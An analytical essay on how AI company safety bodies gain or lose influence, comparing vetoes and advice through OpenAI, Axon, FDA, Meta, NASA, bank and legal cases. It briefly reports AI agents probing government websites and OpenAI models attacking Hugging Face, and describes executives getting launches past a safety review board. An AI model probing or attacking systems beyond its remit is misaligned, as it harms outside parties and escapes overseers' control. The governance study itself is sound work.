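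That pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. In September it paused training again after its agents probed government websites. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

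Altman announced the August pause himself, and none of these reports identifies a safety body that asked for it. At least two of the pauses followed an incident that everybody in the company knew about. Executives and safety staff could both see the risk in those cases, and an executive who sees a risk of 0.9 holds the model whether or not anyone has a veto. So the pauses show that OpenAI's leaders will pause over some risks, but they are little evidence of what happens when safety staff object to a risk that the leaders would accept.

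The early August pause is more interesting because it came from a test result. Long before OpenAI had a Critical model, it committed in its Preparedness Framework to requiring safeguards during the development of any such model. When the evidence on Astra approached that level, staff could point to a rule that the leadership had already adopted. A written threshold acts partly as a veto, since the leadership has to break or change a public promise to go ahead. Advisers also don't have to argue about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI released Astra in September with extra safeguards, including monitoring that it admitted would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so the rule changed the conditions of the release and probably its date.

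### Testers outvoted by good numbers

There is better evidence of OpenAI disregarding a warning in a case that didn't involve the SAG. Before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because automated tests looked good and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. The following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company called this the wrong decision.

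The people deciding knew the testers' view, but they had numbers that pointed the other way, while the testers had only an impression. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the measurements look fine. That gives weight to advice like the testers', though the company still decides whether a problem is serious enough.

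### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, shows more clearly how an advisory body works because its ethics board published its disagreements. Axon set up the board in 2018 with outside experts on policing, civil liberties and technology, who could advise but not block. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras. Axon agreed, giving up a product that police forces might well have bought.

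In 2022, after about a year of discussion, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board publicly objected to the plan, which went well beyond the trial it had rejected. Within days, Smith had paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members had resigned.

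The facial recognition case suggests that outside advisers can change a commercial decision without a veto. The drone case shows that an executive can ignore a clear vote when he feels strongly about a product, roughly like the executive with a threshold of 0.8. The drones still didn't go ahead at that point, because members resigned in public and made it difficult for Axon to proceed. They could resign without losing their jobs because Axon wasn't their employer. Resigning would be much harder for a safety group made up of a company's own staff.

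A company that accepts advice can also reverse its decision later. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, six years after the company had accepted the board's recommendation against it. The board no longer existed in its old form, and the original arrangement did not require Axon to consult anyone before reversing its decision.

### How often regulators follow their advisers

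One or two cases can't show how often advice is followed, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sought advice in public often enough to calculate a rate. It asks committees of outside experts about difficult decisions on drugs and medical devices. The experts vote, usually in an open meeting, but the vote doesn't bind the agency.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019, *The Milbank Quarterly*) examined all 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than its advisers. Disagreement was more common when the committee itself was divided, which makes sense if a close vote is less informative.

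A later study of drugs alone, by Daval and colleagues (2023) in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of 298 committee votes between 2010 and 2021. The agency approved new drugs 97% of the time when a committee supported them, but turned them down only 67% of the time when a committee opposed them.

One of those disagreements was over aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of eleven committee members voted that the company's main favourable trial wasn't adequate evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June under a faster procedure that relies on indirect signs of benefit, and three committee members resigned. In 2024 the manufacturer announced that it would stop selling the drug.

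The 67% figure is the most relevant one for AI companies because a safety body's influence depends on what happens when it says no. The FDA has no revenue at stake in the product, its advisers vote in public, and it often has to explain an unpopular departure from their advice to Congress and the press. A chief executive hears private advice about her own company's product. She is unlikely to follow unwelcome advice more often than the FDA does, unless her advisers have already softened it.

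The FDA's rate of agreement with its committees is hard to compare with an AI developer's, because the agency chooses which decisions go to a committee, and these are disproportionately the close ones. An AI safety body that reviewed every launch would face many easy cases, so its developer would agree with it much more often, even if it had no more influence.

### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

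The Oversight Board at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has had both binding and advisory powers since 2020. Its members are outside experts, paid through a trust that Meta funded, who review the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts. Meta must carry out a ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

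Meta appears to have complied with the board's rulings on individual posts. By the board's own count in 2025, Meta had also implemented, or reported progress on, about three quarters of the board's policy recommendations. That figure is generous because it includes partial changes and unfinished work.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board used both its binding and its advisory power in a single case. It reviewed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video online because it considered the speech newsworthy. The board issued a binding order to remove the video, and Meta complied. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but this was only advice, and Meta declined.

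Meta chose which questions the board could decide and which it could only advise on, so this record is weak evidence that binding power works and advice mostly works. Meta gave the board the final say where an unwelcome ruling would do the company little harm. Removing one video has almost no effect on Meta, whereas suspending a head of government can lose it access to a country. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the board for an opinion. The board later criticised the changes as hasty.

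A model release is much closer to the expensive kind of question. Meta's example therefore gives some reason to doubt that a company will leave a binding power intact once its use becomes expensive. The 2025 agreements between OpenAI and two state attorneys general are more reassuring, because the company can't end them by itself.

### Refusals that leave no trace

All of these records cover only what happened after someone made a proposal, so they miss the proposals that nobody made. Marino modelled this effect, which can make a powerful veto appear to do nothing.

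Suppose the company of the executive with a threshold of 0.8, who can see the risk, considers 100 models whose risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a veto, she launches 80. If the safety body has a veto, she knows it will refuse anything above 0.4, so she drops those models or sends them back for more work. She proposes the other 40, and the body approves them all. The veto has halved the number of launches, but the record shows no refusals, just as it would if the body approved everything it was given.

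Advice has a similar problem, because advisers who know that the chief executive will reject a three-month delay may ask for two weeks instead. She will agree, and the company can then truthfully report that it always follows its safety advice. OpenAI's rules make this more likely, because under them the SAG tries to keep its recommendations targeted and undisruptive. Staff whose objections have no effect may also stop raising them, which leaves the executive with none to override.

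Meta's Oversight Board provides rare evidence that an oversight body can change a company's decisions without overruling them. After the board picks a post to review, Meta sometimes decides that it made a mistake and reverses itself before the board rules. The board publishes short decisions on some of these cases. OpenAI's committee may have a similar effect. Kolter testified that it held up many models by asking for more data, which suggests that its influence went beyond its two formal requests for delay.

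To measure this, a company would need to record what the product team planned to release, when, and with which safeguards, before the safety body first saw each model. Comparing that plan with what the company shipped would show how much the review had changed, including changes the team made because it expected an objection. Teams could pad their first plans to look flexible, so the record would need dates and some independent checking. A developer could keep this record for its next ten releases with very little effort, and let an outside reviewer read it if the details are too sensitive to publish.

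## Whether a safety body can be independent of the executives it checks

The estimates of what a veto adds have so far assumed that a safety body knows the risk and that its members keep their posts. At most companies, executives control both its information and its membership. A chief executive who can't overrule a safety officer may still be able to replace her, show her a summary instead of the test results, or move her staff to other teams.

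Nadia and Ruth are two invented safety officers. No release can go ahead without Nadia's signature, but the chief executive appointed her and can move her to another job next week, and the product team writes the summary she reads. Ruth can only advise, but she has a five-year term that only the outside directors can cut short. Her testers have the same access to each model as its developers, and she attends every board meeting. In the invented launch with the leaking filter, Nadia may never learn that testers got through in 9 of 60 attempts. If she does, she knows she could lose her post for refusing to sign. Ruth can show the directors that result the same day, and the chief executive then has to explain to them, as his employers, why he still wants to launch. Ruth probably has more effect on that launch than Nadia does.

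A veto still has one advantage over secure advice, because an executive can ignore advice without doing anything but can only get around a veto by a deliberate act that other people will notice. If the directors accept the chief executive's explanation, Ruth can do nothing more. Nadia can refuse to sign, if she finds out and is brave enough, and the chief executive then has to remove her before he can launch.

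### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why Nadia's signature may have so little effect. The paper introduced the distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (control over the outcome). In its model, a boss and a subordinate, such as a board of directors and its managers, choose among several projects, and each can spend effort on learning how good the projects are. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse by herself. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could overrule him.

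Their formulas also show how much the right to overrule is worth. Let *E* be the chance that the directors understand the options and *e* the chance that the managers do. Let *α* be the average share of the best possible result that the directors get from the managers' favourite plan. Leaving aside the effort of learning about the options, directors who can overrule their managers expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* of the best result. Directors who have handed over the decision expect *eα* + (1 − *e*)*E*. The difference is *eE*(1 − *α*), the chance that both sides understand the options multiplied by the share of the best result that the directors lose when the managers choose.

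Suppose the managers understand the options 90% of the time and their favourite plan gives the directors 60% of the best result.

| Chance that the directors understand the options | Result if the managers decide | Result if the directors can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 59% |
| 50% | 59% | 77% |

The right to overrule adds about 4 points by itself, and so does better information, but the two together add 22. In this example, executives who control what the directors learn could therefore cut the value of the right to overrule from 18 points to 4 by withholding that information, without changing any rule.

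A safety body can end up deferring to executives even if they hide nothing from it. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss with too many decisions to make, or too little time for each, ends up approving proposals she would have rejected. They add that directors usually have to approve a company's annual report if they wait for the documents before getting involved. The same applies to a safety committee that first hears about a launch two days before it.

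The basic model assumes that the boss would rather approve the subordinate's favourite project than have no project at all. This fits dangerous AI systems badly, because a safety body may well prefer no launch to a bad one. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case in a footnote. If the subordinate has evidence that the boss can check, a boss who knows nothing can refuse until he shows her enough to rule out the harmful project. A veto can therefore bring out information as well as depend on it, which fits Kolter's testimony that his committee delayed OpenAI's models by asking for more data. The method fails if the safety body can't check what it receives, as with a one-page summary that calls the safeguards effective.

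The model also contains an argument against vetoes. If a boss can overrule a subordinate whose aims differ enough from hers, he does better to withhold what he knows, because she would overrule him more often if she were well informed. If the decision is his, he loses nothing by telling her. Engineers may therefore speak more freely to safety staff who can't stop their launch. Joint sign-off reduces this problem because the launch waits until the safety officer is satisfied, but the engineers can still choose which results to show her.

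### Removal: OpenAI's directors in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power in 2023 than any safety body at an AI company has today. It could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholders could vote the directors out. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting ...*, recounts that staff objected to Altman's dismissal, Microsoft intervened as a major investor, and OpenAI rehired him within days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also owned shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him then left the board.

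OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they needed employees and investors to accept the decision. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, they failed to persuade the company's executives and staff that he should go.

In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a boss who has great difficulty reversing a subordinate's decision will do so only when leaving it in place would be worse. The same reasoning applies to directors whose main tool is dismissal. They tend to wait a long time to act, and then have to resolve the whole dispute at once. Ilya Sutskever, who was both a director and the chief scientist of OpenAI, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With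 Musk*.

A committee of OpenAI directors that excludes Altman has gained the power to halt releases, and Kolter swore that it had formally asked for two delays. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an earlier opinion article in *Scientific American*, concluded that the board was "entirely subordinate to Altman", but these events don't support a claim that strong.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, found in 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. A safety body could win a dispute over delaying a launch by two weeks even though the 2023 board lost its dispute over Altman, because a short delay harms employees and investors far less than losing their chief executive. But the 2023 directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive,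 and most of them lost their seats after using it.

### Information: the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Three accounts of the board describe how people can get around a reviewer without overruling it.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

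The same account says Altman failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about this test at the Musk trial. Microsoft offered a version of the model through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, MEXC reported. Campbell accepted that the model posed no major risk, but she wanted "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably". Microsoft denied the story when The New York Times asked about it in 2024, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards. The India test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

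The third account comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who said in sworn testimony reported by Harrison Dupré that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". The model appears to be GPT-4 Turbo, about which Musk's lawyer made the same accusation. Murati's answer concerns what Altman told her and doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without a review.

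Some of this evidence comes from people with reasons to be critical. Musk owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI has argued that he sued mainly to undermine a rival. Murati now runs a competitor too. But she testified under oath, and Microsoft's confirmation of the India tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Altman.

No executive rejected a finding by the safety board in any of these cases. Microsoft ran its tests before asking, and the other two accounts concern what Altman told colleagues about the board's decisions and about whether it had to review a model at all. A stronger veto would not have helped, because the board can't block a model that nobody submits to it. A rule that the safety board itself decides which models need review and sends its decisions straight to the directors might have helped. Toner would then have known at once how many enhancements the safety board had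 approved. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, released a month after the dismissal, sent the SAG's cases to the directors automatically, but the company dropped that rule in 2025.

Unlike most safety staff, Murati was also senior enough, as chief technology officer, to ask the lawyers what they had said. A junior reviewer told that "legal has cleared it" might well have believed it. Murati described a wider pattern in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, saying that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Where that happens, reviewers need the answer in writing from the person who gave it.

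### Reorganisation: OpenAI's preparedness team

A company can also leave a safety body's powers intact but break up the team that supplies its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them. The change reportedly came at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Separate senior people in existing teams took over biological and cyber risks, nobody seems to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

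OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each risk all report to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are responsible for each risk, so the dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain presumably does, and so does the SAG, which reviews all the evidence. But a head of safety with many other duties sees less detail than a group that works on nothing else, and the SAG depends on others to test the models.

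This wasn't the first change of its kind, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* showed in April 2025.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The company disbands its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people, and both of its leaders leave |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, head of preparedness, moves to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaces him |
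| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, resigns, and other departments absorb his team |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, who led work on safety, leaves |
| Spring 2025 | Candela gives up the preparedness job for a project in healthcare, and the company spreads the team's work across several others |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro joins from Anthropic as head of preparedness |
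| July 2026 | The Financial Times dates the end of the preparedness team to this month, which OpenAI disputes |

By April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson was describing preparedness work as divided among teams, with governance consolidated under the SAG. OpenAI then hired a new head of preparedness, and Altman said this would let him "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch. Six months later, the company again described preparedness work as having several leaders, and the denial quoted by Constantin doesn't mention Scandinaro.

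People in this industry change jobs often, and some of these moves were voluntary. Candela said he wanted to go back to hands-on work. But turnover weakens a safety body even when nobody intends it to. Its members need colleagues who will tell them about problems, and those relationships take time to build. A new head of preparedness also doesn't know what warnings the previous one gave or what executives promised in return. One former employee told Obsolete that even staff found it hard to work out which safety promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them, and who was responsible for them.

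A safety body's independence also depends on its budget. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the Superalignment team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. A team in that position may keep its title and leaders but be unable to run the tests that would support an objection.

There is a good argument for spreading safety staff across product teams. Rumman Chowdhury led an ethics team that Twitter dissolved after Musk bought the company. In Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, she said that her team worked well as an engineering unit inside the core product. In her view, policy and research units have less effect because "You have to be invited to the product table." Aghion and Tirole's model supports her, since people who work beside the developers learn more. But the product's managers may then decide the safety staff's pay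 and promotion. A company could get much of the benefit of both arrangements by seating safety staff with the product team and giving someone outside it the power to evaluate and move them.

Reorganising the team hasn't obviously reduced OpenAI's willingness to hold a model back. About two months after the reported change, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told British MPs that "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. Somebody was still testing for those faults and could get executives to pay attention. But this was one decision, made while the company was under heavy pressure, and the effects of losing a specialist team would probably take longer to appear.

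### What stronger risk officers did at banks

Banks have had risk officers for much longer than AI companies have had safety groups, and some of those officers lost their posts shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. Madelyn Antoncic, chief risk officer of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, warned against taking on too much risk. Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government regulators, and the bank collapsed in September 2008.

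Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used hand-collected data to build an index of how strong and independent risk management was at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. The index covers whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

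Banks whose risk controls scored high in 2006, before the crisis, held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that later lost much of their value, traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets, and had a lower risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. The 2013 version in The Journal of Finance, also titled *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covers 1995 to 2010. Banks with a higher score in one year had a lower risk of extreme losses in the next and earned more on their assets, so strong risk officers don't seem to have reduced their banks' profits over that period as a whole.

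A cautious bank may both choose a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous mortgages, in which case the officer may deserve little of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each company with itself in other years, which removes constant differences in caution between companies, and by controlling for the chief executive's pay incentives and the quality of corporate governance. They also adjusted for the possible effect of past risk on the strength of a company's current controls. These methods don't fully rule out the possibility that a board became more careful one year and then both promoted its risk officer and sold its mortgages.

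After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act forced many banks to adopt risk committees and the largest to have chief risk officers, whether or not their directors wanted them. This makes the mandate a better test, and at least one comparison based on it found no clear reduction in risk. *Risk governance*, a study from Cranfield University, found instead that bank companies whose boards adopted practices for setting how much risk they were willing to take performed better after regulators intervened. However, these companies may also have differed in how seriously they took the change.

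The officer's standing seems to matter more than whether the post exists. A bank can meet a legal requirement by hiring someone junior and ignoring her. Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures the officer's rank, pay and attention from directors, but not whether she could block a trade. So the best statistical evidence available supports the protections Ruth has, but doesn't show whether adding Nadia's signature would have helped.

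### NASA's technical authority

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them.

The board that investigated the accident found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the safety requirements and approve or refuse every exception to them. The authority would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule, and NASA's headquarters would fund it directly so that the programme's managers couldn't cut its budget.

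NASA set up such an authority in the following two years, but soon redesigned it under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. It gave the role to engineers and safety specialists at its regional centres, who kept separate funding from the projects they checked but worked under the centres' directors. The agency still uses a version of this arrangement, in which engineers who disagree with a project's managers can take the dispute up a separate chain that ends with the administrator.

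The arrangement was seriously tested in June 2006. Foam had come loose again on the previous flight, and some of the foam on the fuel tank still worried the engineers. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that the next shuttle, Discovery, wasn't ready to fly. Griffin decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

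Two officials, O'Connor and Scolese, refused in writing to approve a launch that Griffin, the head of the agency, wanted, and neither lost his post. O'Connor stayed for another five years, and Scolese later served as acting administrator. Their refusal didn't stop the launch, but it ensured that Griffin knew exactly what he was overruling and that everybody else could see he had done so. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 1% chance of disaster usually ends well.

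### Research ethics boards

American institutions that use federal funding to test drugs or procedures on people need approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that checks whether the research treats its subjects fairly and safely. Under federal rules, the institution's officials can't overturn the board's rejection of a study, though they may stop a study it has approved.

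The boards' membership rules also give them some independence. Each board needs at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and one who isn't a scientist, and members can't vote on their own projects. But the institution appoints the members, and most of them work there.

Institutional review boards rarely veto research on human subjects. A survey of 61 institutions for a national commission in the 1970s found that boards asked for changes or more information on roughly half of the proposals they saw and rejected very few. Later research found much the same pattern. The boards may be reluctant to upset their colleagues, or researchers may improve their proposals because they know a board will read them. The number of requested changes somewhat favours the second explanation, though many of the changes concern the wording of consent forms and not the safety of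 the research.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried a more direct test. It invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, and sent three commercial review boards a plan for testing the gel on people. One board approved the plan. The other two rejected it, and a member of one of them called it the riskiest proposal they had seen.

A real company with a dangerous gel could have picked the third board and paid its fee. The two boards that refused had done their work well, but their refusals would not have protected patients, because the applicant could choose its reviewer. An AI company's chief executive has a similar choice if several officers can sign off on a release, or if he selects the outside evaluator for each launch.

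### Protections, and evidence that a body has them

Some protections matter whether a safety body has a veto or only advises. The right-hand column lists evidence that a journalist, auditor or regulator could ask for.

| Protection | What it prevents | Evidence that a body has it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own access to models and raw test results | Managers choosing what it sees | Dated records showing that it received results as early as the product team did |
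| The right to decide what needs review | Launches that skip review or pass as minor updates | Cases where it called in a model that nobody had submitted |
| A direct line to outside directors | Executives misreporting its findings | Papers it sent to the directors itself, and meetings without managers present |
| Removal only by those directors, for stated reasons | Dismissal or a quiet transfer after an objection | A holder who refused something important and still had the post a year later |
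| Staff and computing budget set by the board | Starving it of the means to check claims | Tests that it ran against the product team's wishes |
| Board approval before anyone merges or splits its team | Reorganisation that scatters its expertise | A recorded vote before the change, with the body's own opinion attached |

A safety body first needs access to information, whether its power is advisory or binding. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, the value of a veto is proportional to how often its holder understands the decision. An adviser who knows only what the product team has written can add little to that account. The Deployment Safety Board's problems also began with information, well before anyone had to ask whether its refusal was binding.

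Of the other protections, security of tenure matters most for a veto holder, because removing her is the simplest way to get a launch through. An adviser needs the line to the directors more, because executives can leave her objections unanswered. Ruth could probably manage with a shorter term, but if she lost her seat at board meetings, the chief executive could ignore her memos.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has few written protections for its independence. The company's Safety and Security Committee has more, but it relies heavily on managers for information. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer sees the full evidence but has no published protection against removal. Either company could add the missing protections to its policy in a few pages.

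Written rules are weaker evidence of independence than behaviour, because a company can publish a protected term of office that its executives would ignore under pressure. But a new safety body may not have refused anything yet, so there may be little behaviour to judge. The directors could test it covertly, as the GAO tests federal agencies. Once a year, they could have an outside tester send a made-up safeguards report through the normal review, with a launch date attached and a serious failure buried in an appendix. This would show the directors whether the safety body found the failure, how long the finding took to reach them, and what the managers in between did to it.

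## Who answers for a release, and who answers for a refusal

Protecting a safety officer from dismissal also makes her harder to hold to account. A company that does this needs another way to make people explain both refusals and releases to someone who can impose consequences.

### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Blaming the person at the top is often unfair, because that person may have known nothing about it, and leaders who announce that they take full responsibility often lose nothing by doing so. Blaming the whole organisation also blames people who had no part in the decision.

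Thompson preferred to judge officials individually. He held an official responsible if something she did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, unless she acted under compulsion or couldn't reasonably have known better. He gave little weight to the excuse that someone else would have done the same in her place.

Joint sign-off does fairly well on this test. Neither signatory could have released the model without the other, so neither can claim it would have gone out anyway, and both are fully responsible. In practice, each can still blame the other. After an accident, the chief executive can say the safety officer, whose job was to judge the danger, approved the launch, and the officer can say she accepted the tests and he accepted the risk. Anthropic's policy makes this easy because both people decide the same questions together. A company could reduce the problem by having the officer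 certify the test results and safeguards, and the chief executive certify that the benefits justify the remaining risk. A drug company's Qualified Person already signs for a similarly narrow matter, and can lose the post for certifying carelessly.

Responsibility seems clearer when the safety body only advises, because the executive alone decides. But the executive also controls who hears the advice, and can keep the advisers' objections private or cite their approval if a launch goes wrong.

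The British government did something similar before the invasion of Iraq. On 7 March 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised the prime minister that a second United Nations resolution would be the safest legal course, though there was a reasonable case for invading without one. Ten days later he gave Parliament a short answer that said the war was lawful and mentioned none of his earlier doubts. Goldsmith had reached a firmer view by then, but members of Parliament voted the next day without knowing how close he had thought the question was. The government published the full advice only in 2005, after parts of it had leaked.

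### Blame falls on one kind of mistake

Someone with a veto also faces lopsided incentives. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 200 and otherwise brings benefits worth 5. On average a release is worth about 3, so the model should be released. An officer who gets no credit for the benefits but would lose her career over the damage considers only the 1% chance and refuses.

The chief executive has the opposite problem. Suppose the chance of damage is 10%, which makes a release worth about −15 to everyone together. If his company collects 3 of the 5 in benefits and pays only a twentieth of the damage, the release is worth about 1.7 to the company, so he too is following his incentives when he launches.

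Drug regulation is the usual example of over-caution, but the evidence there is mixed. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. The standard statistical threshold accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that accepting a chance of about 25% would be better for patients with pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment. For prostate cancer the best figure was below 1.5%, so the standard threshold was too lenient. A regulator that applies one rule to very different cases can be too strict in some and too lenient in others, and the same could happen to an AI company that used one standard for a chatbot and a hacking tool.

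A veto also gives an employee influence over matters that have little to do with safety. Shareholders usually elect directors, who choose the chief executive, but nobody elects the safety officer. If every launch needs her signature, she could in principle withhold it until the company drops a military contract she dislikes. A company can limit this by listing the grounds on which she may refuse and requiring her to explain each refusal in writing, so that the directors can see when she refuses on other grounds.

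### Directors and shareholders

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law makes directors answerable for failing to watch over their company. The duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after its staff made illegal payments to doctors. In a 1996 case about the company, the Delaware Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to make sure news of such problems reaches them. The state's Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach the duty if they never set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Poor judgment isn't enough, so most of these claims fail.

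One claim that survived was against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it had sold. Managers had received positive listeria tests in earlier years, but according to the shareholder who sued, the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety, and no regular time for discussing it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. It reasoned that food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors couldn't rely on the company's routine compliance with government inspections.

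A court could reasonably see severe misuse as equally central to a frontier AI developer. OpenAI's directors would probably pass the first half of the test easily, since they have a safety committee that receives briefings. The second half is harder to pass, because a director who received a written warning and did nothing can't claim not to have known. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of safety who knowingly kept a serious warning from the directors might therefore be liable too.

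Shareholders bring Caremark suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people its product hurt. Courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking too much business risk, and in 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's mortgage losses for that reason. A reckless but legal launch might count as business risk. But California now requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so directors who knowingly let a company break its framework would be letting it break the law. That is much closer to what the Caremark duty covers, though a court would still have to accept the argument.

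Directors face much less legal danger if they hold a model back. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's mission. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the registration statement for its share sale, warns investors that this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Investors who buy shares after reading that warning will find it hard to complain about a delay.

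Investors won't be able to vote out Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to NDTV Profit, the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so they would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do it. This protects safety decisions from investors who want faster launches, but it also keeps them from punishing a board for being careless.

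### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover how large AI developers govern themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. GovAI notes that the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out what the EU's AI Act requires. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

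| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | A published framework describing how the company approaches it | A published framework describing it "in detail" | Separate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and auditing severe risks |
| Named responsibility | None | Three contacts for official inquiries | Senior managers for each role; the one who monitors risk can't run the business that creates it |
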